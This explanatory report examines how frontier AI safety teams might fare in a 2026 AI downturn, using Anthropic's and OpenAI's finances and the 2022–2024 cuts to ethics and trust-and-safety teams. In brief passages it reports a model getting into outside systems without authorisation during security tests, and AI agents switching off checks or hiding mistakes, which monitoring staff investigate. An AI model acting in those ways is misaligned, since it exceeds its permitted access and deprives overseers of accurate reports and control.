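# How frontier AI safety teams would fare in an AI industry downturn

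## What frontier safety teams do, and what an AI downturn is

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Each employs people to keep those models from causing severe harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by acting against the company's instructions. The staff, computing power and procedures that a developer devotes to this work make up its frontier safety function. Customers and investors fund this work, as they do everything else the developer does, and in the autumn of 2026 many investors lost confidence in AI. How badly a shortage of money would hurt safety work depends on what the work consists of and on which source of funding shrinks.

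### The parts of the frontier safety function

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. It produces training methods, tests for deceptive behaviour and techniques for interpreting a model's internal workings. The results are used mostly by colleagues training the company's next model, who adopt whatever works, sometimes years after the research began. The research takes a lot of computing power because many experiments involve training several versions of a model and comparing them.

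Dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could give serious help with, for example, a biological or cyber attack, run on a shorter timescale. Testers might have the model attack a practice network to see how far it can break in, or compare how well novices solve laboratory problems with and without its help. They use the evidence to judge whether the model has reached a risk threshold in the company's safety framework, the published policy that states which tests the company runs and what it does when a model reaches such a threshold. Executives need that judgement before they can decide on a release. Outside organisations also do some of the testing, on terms that can be costly for the developer. Some of Anthropic's agreements with outside evaluators expose it to unlimited liability for certain claims by third parties, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ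 as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). The testing itself also carries risks, and *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed incidents in which its model got into real outside systems without authorisation during security tests.

When a model turns out to be dangerous in the wrong hands, the company can still sell it with safeguards, which are the filters, monitoring and access rules that limit misuse of a released model. Software screens users' requests and the model's answers, and staff fix the software when someone finds a way round it. Product teams rely on this work every day, and it costs more as the number of conversations grows.

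Internal monitoring covers the developer's own use of its models. AI companies now use agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, to write code and run experiments on internal systems. Monitoring staff log and review what the agents do, and investigate when an agent switches off a check or hides a mistake. Security staff and research managers act on the findings.

Policy and compliance staff write the safety framework, decide what evidence satisfies it, publish the results and answer regulators. Their workload depends on the company's models and has little to do with its finances. Anthropic warned investors in November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" its own framework's definition of AI dramatically speeding up progress, which would bring extra safety rules into force (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).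 Required safety work may therefore be about to grow while AI shares are falling.

Outsiders often count the work of two other kinds of team as "AI safety". Responsible-AI teams, often called AI ethics teams, review a company's AI products for unfairness, privacy violations and other harms to people. Trust-and-safety teams write and enforce a platform's rules against abuse, including by moderating content. With the same chatbot, a responsible-AI team would check whether it marks down job applicants with foreign names, trust-and-safety staff would ban an account that uses it to run romance scams, and frontier safety staff would test whether it could talk an amateur through growing a pathogen. Technology companies cut the first two kinds of team heavily between 2022 and 2024, and those cuts are the nearest precedent for what might happen to frontier safety teams.

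Safeguards work is hard to separate from trust and safety work, since both involve catching and banning abusive customers. Banning them can be expensive. Nolan reports that Anthropic estimated 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. That would be roughly $1.7 to $2.3 billion of the $33.24 billion it took in over the first nine months of the year.

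### How a frontier developer pays its bills

Revenue is the first source of money, and at a frontier developer it can rise or fall quickly. Customers who pay by usage can use less next month. Such sales supplied 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, Franzen writes, and much of the company's revenue comes without a long-term commitment from the customer. Revenue is also somewhat concentrated, with five customers accounting for about a quarter of it in the first nine months.

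A developer that spends more than it earns has to raise the difference. It can sell equity, meaning new shares, to private investors in a funding round or to the public in an initial public offering (IPO). It can also borrow, but debt is more dangerous to a company whose income might drop, because the company has to repay lenders but not shareholders. Convertible notes are loans that the lender may exchange for shares.

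Most of Anthropic's spending goes on computing. The company reported roughly $17 billion in operating expenses for the first half of 2026. By Franzen's breakdown, $8.95 billion of that was for computing and infrastructure, $3.17 billion for sales, marketing and partnerships, and $3.15 billion for personnel. The payroll for all staff was therefore under a fifth of the total, and dismissing safety researchers would save only part of that, plus the cost of whatever computing power they use.

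Much of the computing bill is also very hard to reduce. Developers reserve data-centre capacity years ahead because booking early is cheaper and they fear running out. The contracts can require them to pay for capacity they never use. One of Anthropic's equipment leases alone comes to about $125.2 billion in rent over five years, and the company warns that missing certain payments could put it in default on other agreements.

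### Three kinds of downturn

People say "the AI bubble bursts" of several different events, and they would reach safety staff by different routes.

A valuation fall is a drop in the price of AI companies' shares, which does not necessarily reduce their cash. It affects pay budgets first, because AI companies pay their staff partly in shares. If the share price halves, so does the value of that part of their pay, and the company must make up the difference or lose staff. It is unclear how much this would affect safety researchers in particular. Anthropic says many of its employees joined for its safety mission, and it lists as a business risk that they might leave if they felt the company was not living up to it. A falling share price may matter less to those employees than how management responds.

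Shareholders who have lost money may also press for lower costs, but their influence depends on who holds the votes. According to the cover pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its co-founders hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote through a special share, and a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board. Outside investors can therefore complain or sell their shares, but they cannot outvote the co-founders.

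A funding contraction is a period in which AI companies cannot raise the money their plans require. It often follows a fall in valuations, but the two are separate. To raise $20 billion, a company worth $1.4 trillion must sell about 1.4% of itself, and one worth $1.25 trillion must sell 1.6%, a trivial difference to the existing owners. A contraction begins when too few investors will buy at any price the company will accept. The first things affected are plans, such as data centres not yet under contract, the next very large training run, and hires that managers intended to make. Safety teams would face a hiring freeze and more competition for time on the company's computers. How soon this happened would depend on the company's losses. A company losing billions each quarter has to start choosing what to cut within months, while one that covers its costs can wait out a bad year.

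A revenue slump is a fall in what customers pay for AI products. It is the worst of the three for a company with long computing contracts, since income drops at once while the largest cost stays the same. Management then cuts whatever it can cut quickly, which means marketing, short-term computing and staff. A slump could also help safety work, because a developer with fewer customers has idle machines that it must pay for anyway, and running safety tests on them would add almost no cost. But safety teams might not get those machines, as the people training the next model would want them too.

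### The position in December 2026

Valuations are plainly falling. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI developers use, lost a third of its value in under six weeks, falling from a peak of $5.54 trillion on October 9 to about $3.71 trillion on November 17, according to Barmann (2026) in *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market*. Drawing on the Associated Press, Barmann also lists public hostility to data centres and the prospect of a less friendly Congress as worries.

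Companies that build and rent out data centres already face something close to a funding contraction. Wang (2026), in *Analysis-Anthropic IPO stands alone as AI market jitters sideline others*, reported in October that rising interest rates had helped drive down the shares and bonds of AI operators such as CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI companies. Switch, Nscale, SB Energy and several others had postponed or withdrawn their listings. By November, investors feared that CoreWeave would be unable to borrow enough for its near-term growth. Frontier developers are customers of such firms, so computing capacity could arrive late even for a developer with plenty of cash.

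OpenAI is still raising money, but less than it sought and at a lower valuation. In September it set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. When demand fell short, it cut the target to as much as $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. By the start of December it had secured about $11 billion and had given investors more time to commit, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026), which summarises *Financial Times* reporting. OpenAI has also postponed its IPO to the first half of 2027.

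These sums are not large compared with the company's spending. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026), also citing the *Financial Times*, reports that OpenAI made an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter. The $11 billion would not cover that loss, though operating losses usually include some non-cash costs, such as pay in shares. Investors have complained that OpenAI's finances are opaque. In September it told them to expect annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) of $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had told them a month earlier. Outsiders cannot easily judge how long its reserves would last. Still, OpenAI is much more exposed to a funding contraction than the other company.

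Anthropic went public as planned in the middle of all this, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19. The offer price was $83.00, above the $70 to $78 range it had first given investors. Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that the offering had raised about $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold shares. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought a further $26.0 billion of non-voting shares in a private sale at the same price, bringing Anthropic's total to about $117.6 billion before fees. The often-quoted figure of $81 billion leaves out both the private sale and the extra shares that the underwriting banks had an option to buy.

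Anthropic's shares closed their first day at $97.17, 17% above the IPO price, while the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). The company raised more than $100 billion in one of the worst months for AI shares, so it is not suffering a funding contraction, although the listing fell short of the valuation of up to $2 trillion that investors had earlier talked about.

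Anthropic had $146.6 billion in liquidity before that, as of September 30, counting cash, short-term investments and an unused credit line, reports Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The figure comes from its prospectus, filed on October 26 and amended on November 2. Operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of the year, partly because of the timing of payments. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated from the October filing that Anthropic had raised $141 billion in its history and still had $131 billion of it.

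The same filing shows that Anthropic lost $693 million from running its business in the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.3 billion. Its reported net loss was far larger, at $80.7 billion, one of the largest half-year losses any company has recorded. About $72.4 billion of that came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments. Suppose a company borrows $1 billion through a note that the lender can exchange for a fixed number of shares, worth $1 billion at the time. If the share price triples, the note entitles the lender to shares worth $3 billion. A company that carries the note in its accounts at current value must record the extra $2 billion as a loss, even though it has paid nothing and the loss arose because its own shares gained value. Had Anthropic's valuation fallen, the same rule would have produced a paper profit. Another $8.72 billion of non-cash charges involved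 other financial instruments, and together the two items slightly exceed the net loss.

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | about 144% | about 47% |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |

Anthropic's third-quarter results are a better guide to its vulnerabilities. The company blamed its return to a loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice, at prices well above those in its long contracts, and on $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off revenue growth. Sales still rose by nearly half in three months, so the loss did not come from a revenue slump.

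Anthropic's spending commitments would make a slump dangerous. The company has signed purchase agreements and leases worth about $895.4 billion, "substantially all" of it for computing and infrastructure, according to the amended prospectus that Rijo quotes. The payments run for up to two decades, and the total equals about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) concludes that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars for the spending to pay off.

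By a rough calculation, Anthropic would lose about $5.7 billion a quarter if its revenue fell 30% from its third-quarter level and its costs did not fall. Its September liquidity would cover that loss for more than six years, even without the IPO money. But costs will rise, because Anthropic has to pay for the new data centres. The danger is therefore that revenue stops growing while contracted payments keep rising, even if sales never fall.

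### What counts as a cut to safety

A company in trouble cuts many things, so layoffs among safety researchers would prove little by themselves. It is more useful to ask whether safety work shrinks by more than the rest of the company, by about as much, or by less. Suppose a developer with 5,000 employees, 300 of them in frontier safety, dismisses 10% of its staff. If 30 safety employees go, the cut to safety is proportional. If 90 go, management has treated safety as more dispensable than other work, and if only 10 go, it has protected safety.

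Headcount is an incomplete measure of how a safety team is faring, because safety staff can keep their jobs but lose their computing power. It also leaves out workload. A new model needs the same tests whether the company has 5,000 employees or 4,500, so cutting safety staff by the same percentage as everyone else can still leave tests undone. Evaluation coverage accounts for both computing power and workload. It is the share of the testing a safety framework calls for that the available staff and computing power can carry out. A developer can also shrink safety's share of its workforce without dismissing anyone. If the 300 safety posts stay frozen while the other 4,700 double, safety goes from 6% of the company to about 3%.

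## What was cut from ethics and trust-and-safety teams, 2022–2024

The technology industry's last downturn came in 2022 and 2023. Companies had hired fast during the pandemic, and they cut jobs when growth slowed and share prices fell. *Tech layoffs shrink ‘trust and safety’ teams*, NBC News Clone's reworked copy of an NBC News article, reports that they announced nearly 160,000 job cuts in 2022 and another 101,000 in the first weeks of 2023.

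Trust-and-safety teams lost far more people than responsible-AI teams, which were small to begin with. Responsible-AI losses at Microsoft, Meta, Google, Amazon and Twitter together were still "in the dozens" by March 2023, according to *Big tech companies cut AI ethics staff, raising safety concerns*, a *Financial Times* article reposted by Creatori di Futuro. Trust-and-safety teams employed thousands, and Twitter alone shed about 1,200 of those jobs in seven months.

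### The cuts, company by company

Meta was among the first to close a whole team. In September 2022 it disbanded Responsible Innovation, a group of about two dozen engineers and ethics specialists who looked for harm that new products might do to society. According to *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022), the company had reported its first fall in revenue since going public, and its shares had lost more than half their value since January. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had already warned that teams would shrink. Meta told *The Wall Street Journal* that it still supported the team's aims and would find other roles for most members, though it did not promise one to everybody. By March 2023, Meta was saying that most of them were still at the company and working directly with product teams, according to *Microsoft and Amazon have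 cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023).

Meta also had a separate Responsible AI team, which it broke up more slowly. The company began moving its members closer to the product groups in 2022 and laid some of them off in 2023. That November it split up the rest, according to TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*. Most went to the division that builds generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure, a spokesperson said in Newsio's *Facebook-parent Meta breaks up its Responsible AI team* (2023). They kept their jobs but no longer had a manager who worked only on responsible AI, and it is hard to tell from outside how much of their old work they continued.

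Elon Musk completed his $44 billion purchase of Twitter (renamed X in July 2023) in late October 2022 and dismissed about half the staff within days. All but one of the 18 members of the machine-learning ethics team lost their jobs, according to a *Washington Post* article that Prasashan reposted. The team studied bias in Twitter's algorithms. It had helped to fix photo-cropping software that seemed to favour white faces, and had offered prizes to outsiders who could demonstrate other biases. Bove reports that the team's members knew Musk meant to close it and rushed to publish months of research before the sale went through.

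Twitter kept cutting after that first round. In December it disbanded its Trust and Safety Council, a panel of outside advisers. *Twitter cuts workers addressing hate speech and trust and safety* (Wagner, 2023) reports that in January 2023 the company dismissed at least a dozen more people in Dublin and Singapore, including its head of site integrity for the Asia-Pacific region. Ella Irwin, who by then ran trust and safety, disputed parts of that account. She said Twitter had removed roles in areas without enough "volume" to justify them, merged teams that had two leaders, and added staff to handle appeals.

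Microsoft's Ethics and Society team, which helped product designers apply the company's AI principles, lost most of its members before the company's layoffs. At its largest, in 2020, it had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers. A reorganisation in October 2022 left it with about seven. The newsletter Platformer obtained a recording of the meeting that followed, in which John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told the team that Microsoft's top executives wanted the newest OpenAI models in customers' hands "at a very high speed", and that this was why most of its members were moving elsewhere. When one employee asked him to reconsider, he refused, but assured the group that the team was "evolving" and would not go away. On March 6, 2023, the remaining members learned in a video meeting that Microsoft was closing the team, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one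 of its responsible AI teams*.

The team had been reviewing products that Microsoft was in a hurry to launch. In 2022 it wrote a memo warning that Bing Image Creator, a text-to-image tool, could imitate living artists so well that people would struggle to tell the results from the originals. The team proposed blocking prompts that contained living artists' names. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in several countries without doing so. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns.

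Microsoft also disputed the implication that it was spending less on responsible AI. It told Platformer that its overall investment in this work was rising, and that over six years it had increased the number of people responsible for it in product teams and in its Office of Responsible AI, which sets company-wide rules. It told reporters that fewer than ten people had lost their jobs and that hundreds still worked on these issues. Its statement in *‘It’s an especially bad time’* (Duffy, 2023) also pointed to "net new, dedicated responsible AI teams".

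All of this could be true, because a company can close a team of seven and still employ more people on the same problem than it did the year before. But an increase over six years could include a fall in the last one, and Microsoft published no yearly headcounts or budgets with its statements. A total also doesn't show whether anyone took over the closed team's work. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology, told Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, that Microsoft had built ethical principles into its organisation but that the arrangement was probably not stable in the long term without a central team.

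In January 2023, Google announced 12,000 job cuts, roughly 6% of its workforce (Fortune, 2023). Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds content-moderation tools, reportedly lost at least a third of its staff in the weeks around that announcement. A spokesperson for Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not comment on Jigsaw. A person close to the company told the *Financial Times* that Google also laid off some employees who oversaw AI ethics, but Google would not say how many. A spokesperson told Bove that the claims were inaccurate and that Google was still investing in its responsible-AI teams.

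Amazon's streaming platform Twitch cut about 400 of its 2,500 employees in March 2023. It eliminated its new responsible-AI team, a handful of people who examined whether its recommendations treated streamers fairly. Twitch instead made everyone working on AI products accountable for bias, according to the *Financial Times*. It also lost about 15% of the staff who police abuse on the platform, according to former employees in Bloomberg Law's *Twitch Cuts in Safety, AI Ethics Raise Concerns Among Ex-Workers* (2023). Twitch publicly blamed the wider economy. A former safety employee told Duffy that the company had recently expanded its outsourcing of abuse reports and seemed to think it could therefore spare some of its own staff.

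Snap, the maker of Snapchat, had only a few people working full-time on machine-learning fairness, and one of them lost their job in the summer of 2022. A former employee told the *Washington Post* that this derailed the company's new working group on the subject.

### The staffing figures that Australia obtained from X

Most of these numbers come from former employees and company spokespeople. Australia's online-safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, got better numbers from X by issuing a legal notice in June 2023. The notice required X to give its staff numbers for October 27, 2022, the day before Musk's takeover, and for May 31, 2023. The regulator published X's answers in *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024).

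| Role, worldwide | October 27, 2022 | May 31, 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trust-and-safety staff, including contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Engineers working on trust and safety | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Public policy staff | 68 | 15 | −78% |
| Content moderators employed by the company | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Content moderators on contract | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |

Twitter cut contract moderators the least. They review posts one at a time, mostly in response to complaints that someone has to answer. The heaviest losses were among engineers who worked on safety problems and policy staff, whose jobs include dealing with governments. Before the takeover, Twitter had one safety engineer for roughly every 10 moderators, and seven months later it had one for every 43. It also eliminated small local teams. In Australia, it had three policy employees and one trust-and-safety employee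 in October 2022, and none by May 2023.

X supplied the figures itself, and the regulator found that X had failed to comply with the notice because several of its first answers were wrong, badly incomplete or irrelevant. X later filled some of the gaps.

It is also unclear whether the total of 4,062 includes the moderators. For the Asia-Pacific region, X listed 111 trust-and-safety staff but 2,053 moderators, so the staff figure there cannot include the moderators. If the worldwide total does include them, trust-and-safety staff in other jobs fell from 1,342 to 493, or by 63%. If it does not, they fell by 30%. Either way, the percentage drop was more than double that for moderators, whose numbers fell by 13%, counting employees and contractors together.

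On November 4, 2022, as Twitter's first layoffs went through, its head of safety, Yoel Roth, wrote that they had affected about 15% of the trust-and-safety organisation, compared with about 50% of the whole company. He added that front-line moderators were the least affected. Engadget reported his statement in *Twitter’s Head of Safety says election integrity is ‘top priority’*.

Roth's 15% figure is plausible for that day but much too low as a measure of Twitter's overall loss of safety staff. That loss had doubled to 30% by the end of May, and it was more than half among the moderators Twitter employed directly. Roth may also have left out the safety engineers, if they reported to the engineering department. The ranking holds up, since contract moderators were still the least affected group in May. Roth resigned within weeks and told an audience at the end of November that Twitter no longer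 had enough people for safety work, according to Reuters' *Twitter not safer under Elon Musk* (2022).

A much more alarming estimate from the same month looks doubtful. Fortune (2022) reported an estimate by Platformer's Casey Newton that Twitter had cut about 4,400 of its 5,500 contractors, many of whom moderated content. That would have left 1,100 contractors of every kind, but X counted 2,305 contract moderators the following May. Perhaps Twitter rehired contractors, or the two counts cover different groups. Either way, the estimate is a poor guide to how many moderators Twitter lost for good.

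### What happened to the work afterwards

Twitter responded more slowly to reports of hate after the takeover. The median response time rose from 10 hours to 12 for reports about tweets, an increase of 20%, and from 16 hours to 28 for reports about direct messages, an increase of 75%. One possible reason for the gap is that Twitter had software that looked for hateful tweets but relied entirely on users' complaints to find hateful direct messages.

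Fewer staff may have been only part of the problem, because the workload also seems to have grown. In Australia, Twitter received about 865,000 reports of hateful conduct in the nine months before the takeover and about 830,000 in the seven months after it. That is a rise from roughly 3,100 reports a day to 3,800, or 23%. If reports rose as fast elsewhere, even a team of constant size might have fallen behind.

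The decisions themselves barely changed, at least by the one available measure. Twitter upheld 0.86% of Australian reports of rule breaches before the takeover and 0.75% after it, and the regulator saw no significant difference. This is only mildly reassuring, because Twitter rejected more than 99% of reports in both periods and nobody outside the company knows how many of those deserved action. If moderators had become twice as likely to miss real abuse, the percentage might have moved only a little, particularly if abuse was rising at the same time.

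There is evidence that hate speech on Twitter rose after Elon Musk's takeover. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, found that the weekly average of antisemitic tweets in English roughly doubled, from 6,204 to 12,762. Researchers at the University of Southern California reportedly found that users who posted hate speech were posting nearly twice as much of it per day.

The layoffs can't be blamed for all of that, because Musk also changed the rules. Twitter reinstated 6,103 banned accounts that the regulator understands to be Australian, including 194 banned for hateful conduct, and gave none of them extra scrutiny. It reportedly reinstated more than 62,000 accounts worldwide. eSafety Commissioner Julie Inman Grant called the combination of fewer staff and returning offenders "a bit of a perfect storm" in her office's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety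 staff*. Of the results, the slower responses are the most likely to have come from the staff cuts. The doubling in antisemitic tweets could have happened even if Twitter had kept all its moderators.

Other platforms loosened their rules too. Meta, X and YouTube dropped 17 policies against hate speech, harassment and misinformation between November 2022 and November 2023, according to the Shorenstein Center's *Information quality may decrease as companies cut back on trust and safety*. Measuring the effects of the layoffs at those companies would be difficult for the same reason.

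### Safety cuts against company-wide layoffs

Some of the 2022 and 2023 layoffs cut a larger share of safety staff than of the rest of the company, but others did not.

| Team | What the team lost | What the company lost |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Responsible Innovation | The whole team, mostly through transfers | 13% of staff two months later |
| Twitter, machine-learning ethics | 17 of 18 people | About 50% in the same round |
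| Twitter, all trust and safety | 30% by May 2023, including contractors | About two-thirds of employees by January 2023 |
| Microsoft, Ethics and Society | Its last seven or so people | 10,000 jobs |
| Google, Jigsaw | At least a third | About 6% |
| Twitch, responsible AI | The whole team | About 16% |
| Twitch, staff who police abuse | About 15% | About 16% |

Trust-and-safety staff were cut no more heavily than their colleagues at the two companies with usable numbers. Twitch cut them almost exactly in proportion to its whole workforce. Twitter cut its safety staff as a whole much less than its overall workforce, but this comparison makes Twitter look better than it should, because the safety count includes thousands of contractors and the company-wide count does not.

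Comparing employees with employees is fairer. Wagner put Twitter's staff losses by January at about 5,000 of 7,500 people, or 67%, and by March the *Washington Post* was describing them as three-quarters. The 52% cut to employed moderators was lighter than the company-wide cut, while the cuts of about 80% to safety engineers and policy staff were slightly heavier. Safety engineers were therefore not obviously a special target, since Twitter cut most of its employees.

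The cuts to Meta's trust-and-safety staff are harder to measure. The company laid off 21,000 people in two rounds, and the Shorenstein Center's summary describes an "outsized effect" on trust and safety but gives no headcount. In February 2023 Meta said that more than 40,000 people worked on safety and security, 15,000 of them reviewing content. It announced the second round a month later, so the figure doesn't reflect all the layoffs. Postings on Indeed with "trust and safety" in the title fell by 70% in the year to January 2023, which suggests that the field as a whole was contracting. But technology companies were advertising fewer jobs of most kinds, so this does not show that safety suffered more than other work.

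Responsible-AI teams clearly did worse than average. Companies that kept most of their other staff eliminated these teams entirely, and Jigsaw, which did related work, lost staff at no less than five times Google's average rate. These cuts still call for some caution, because companies often make layoffs by closing entire units, which is simpler than thinning out every team, and other small units closed at the same time. Meta dropped a 50-person research team working on machine-learning infrastructure, VentureBeat reported, and Microsoft shut teams that worked on virtual and mixed reality (Mackie, 2023, *AI Ethics Team Gutted at Microsoft*). Reporters were also looking for ethics teams that had closed, and did not report on those that survived. Still, Twitter, Microsoft and Twitch all closed such a team within five months, which would be a strange coincidence if managers had been choosing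 at random.

### What caused the cuts

The companies mostly blamed costs. They were under real pressure to spend less, though few were short of money. Alphabet made a profit of $13.9 billion in the third quarter of 2022. That was 26% less than a year earlier, and an activist investor, TCI Fund Management, was publicly demanding lower spending, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). Google announced its layoffs two months after TCI's letter. WRAL TechWire's *Google's Once Happy Offices Feel the Chill of Layoffs* reports that Google's workforce at the end of 2023 was only 4% smaller than a year before. The company had announced a 6% cut, so it was evidently still hiring. In the terms of the previous section, Google and Meta had a fall in valuation, and Meta also had a mild drop in revenue, but neither faced a funding contraction.

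Over-hiring explains some of the rest. Technology companies had expanded quickly during the pandemic, and many had been adding safety and ethics staff since the scandal over foreign propaganda in the 2016 American election. Zuckerberg said in 2023 that Meta had hired many experts outside engineering and now wanted "a more optimal ratio of engineers to other roles". A company correcting for over-hiring would cut a large trust-and-safety department roughly in proportion to its other departments, as Twitch did. Over-hiring is a much weaker explanation for closing a team of seven at a company with hundreds of thousands of employees.

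Microsoft cut its ethics team because it was rushing to launch AI products. Montgomery told the team so, and the timing fits, since the reorganisation that removed most of the team came in October 2022, three months before Microsoft announced 10,000 job cuts. By March 2023 the company had invested $11 billion in OpenAI and was telling investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year. The salaries of a few ethicists were negligible by comparison. The layoffs later closed what little remained of the team. Meta seems to have moved its Responsible AI staff into generative AI products for similar reasons, although it was less open about them.

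Twitter was the only company in the group with a serious cash shortage, and its new owner had created much of it. Musk financed the purchase with almost $13 billion of debt, which cost about $1.5 billion a year in interest. In November 2022 he said Twitter was losing $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year. If that figure included the interest, which is not certain, Twitter would have been close to breaking even without the purchase debt.

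Politics mattered at Twitter too. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led the machine-learning ethics team, said that people misread such work as part of "some like, woke liberal agenda", in remarks published by the Berkman Klein Center (2023). Chowdhury had just lost her job there and was not a neutral witness. But Musk also readmitted thousands of banned users, which saved no money and risked driving off advertisers, so the cuts to safety staff fit what he wanted the platform to be. Twitter's cuts may also have made it easier for other companies to make their own. Katie Paul, who directs the Tech Transparency Project, told Duffy that Twitter's example gave them "cover". That is hard to test, and it cannot explain the closure of Meta's Responsible Innovation team, which happened before Musk owned Twitter.

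Financial pressure explains the timing of most of the layoffs, but it seems to have been the main reason for closing a team in perhaps two cases, Meta's Responsible Innovation and Twitch's responsible-AI team. Even those two companies could easily have paid for the teams. Financial pressure was a minor factor at Microsoft, and there is too little information to judge its role at Jigsaw.

If we count jobs instead of teams, lack of money looks like a more important cause of the cuts, because Twitter cut far more safety staff than any other company whose figures are public. Without its debt, Twitter would probably have kept many of its safety engineers. It would probably have closed the ethics team anyway, since the team's members had expected Musk to do so before he had seen a month's accounts as owner.

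## Why financial pressure falls on prevention work

Two factors help explain why companies close teams they could easily afford: how they choose what to cut, and how much their owners would lose if prevention failed.

### How a savings target reaches a safety team

A round of cuts usually starts with a savings target. Suppose the executives of an AI developer decide to save $200 million a year. They can't reduce some costs, such as long computing contracts, so the whole saving has to come from the rest of the budget. They divide the target among the company's divisions, and each division head works out what the company would lose this year without each team. Without its salespeople it would lose orders, and without the staff who file reports to regulators it would risk fines. The savings from closing a team that tests whether a model could help someone build a weapon are easy to calculate,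 but the team usually can't point to a loss of that kind unless the law requires the tests or customers insist on them.

A senior executive can still protect a team that ranks low, but only while that executive stays at the company and is willing to use their influence on the team's behalf. In a bad year, the same executive will have other teams to defend.

Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. The interviews took place between February and July 2023, during the layoffs, and 18 of the interviewees came from companies with at least 80,000 employees. One had belonged to a team with its own engineers, designers and product managers but no product, so the team had to look around the company for colleagues who would let it help. Another, brought in before a major launch, was told that the product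 would ship in three months whatever the team found.

Many of the interviewees knew how weak their position was. One said that such teams depended on the "whims of people in power" and that their work "really can be wiped out overnight". Several lost their jobs before or after the interviews. One company laid off a senior AI ethics employee, and a volunteer informally took on some of the work.

Financial pressure also weakened teams that survived. Some product teams that had been willing to work with ethics staff stopped when they came under pressure to ship, and ethics staff scaled back their own plans. Ethics staff were most successful when they could say that a change would satisfy a regulator or improve the product. Other concerns rarely got attention. Ahlawat and colleagues call the narrow range of work that remained "minimum viable ethics".

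These interviews are good evidence of how the work felt but weaker evidence of why executives made particular cuts, because nobody interviewed the people who set the budgets. Ahlawat and colleagues also left out legal and policy staff and researchers who never worked with product teams, so their findings apply more directly to responsible-AI teams than to alignment researchers. An alignment researcher whose work might not be useful for three years would presumably find it even harder to justify a budget.

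### Why prevention gets so little credit

An evaluator who persuades the company to delay a release can't point to a result the way a salesperson can point to a $5 million contract. If nobody misuses the model, the delay may have worked, or there may never have been a danger. Ahlawat and colleagues found that this uncertainty made it hard for ethics teams to keep their funding, even when a product team had accepted their advice. One interviewee contrasted the case for ethics work with a proposal that could "contribute 20% to our main goal metric" by the end of the quarter. Product teams typically worked to goals between two weeks and three months away, so they kept postponing anything that would take longer.

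A public failure can quickly change how a company values prevention work. Several interviewees said that handling a crisis well had shown their company why it needed them. But a team that prevents most crises gets few chances to show this, and after a bad crisis, executives may reasonably ask why the team didn't stop it.

Trust-and-safety staff also have trouble getting credit, even though they deal with far more visible problems. For *The End of Trust and Safety?* (2025), Moran and colleagues at the University of Washington interviewed 20 staff from gaming, marketplace and AI platforms after the 2022–2023 layoffs. One suspected that companies were testing "how little moderation they can do", as Jackson (2025) recounts in *A Realist Perspective on Trust & Safety*. Another called the work "a profit enabler" rather than a cost centre. The usual argument for that view is that big advertisers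 don't want their ads next to racist posts.

Jackson doubts that this argument still persuades executives. X lost users and advertisers after its cuts, but by mid-2025 there was some evidence that advertisers were coming back. Meta's shares reached a record high after it loosened its hate-speech rules in January 2025. Share prices are a poor test, because investors were also excited about Meta's AI plans. Still, neither company offered a finance director proof that safety staff pay for themselves.

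A larger set of interviews suggests that these complaints don't come only from people aggrieved at being dismissed. *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From* (Shulruff and Menking, 2026) draws on interviews with 47 current and former trust-and-safety professionals, all but two of whom still worked in the technology sector. They too described having a lot of responsibility and little decision-making power. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025), based on design workshops with 33 people working on content moderation, attributes "chronic underinvestment" to the pursuit of growth and new technology. If that is right, companies give safety work low priority even in good years, and that low priority leads to job losses when they have to cut costs.

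Companies sometimes break up a prevention team before they close it, as Microsoft did with its Ethics and Society team. Moving people to product teams is an easy first step because nobody loses a job and few outsiders notice. The remaining team is then too small to achieve much, so it looks dispensable in the next round of cuts. The people who moved report to product managers, who weigh safety tasks against their own deadlines, and nobody senior is left whose main job is to argue for the work.

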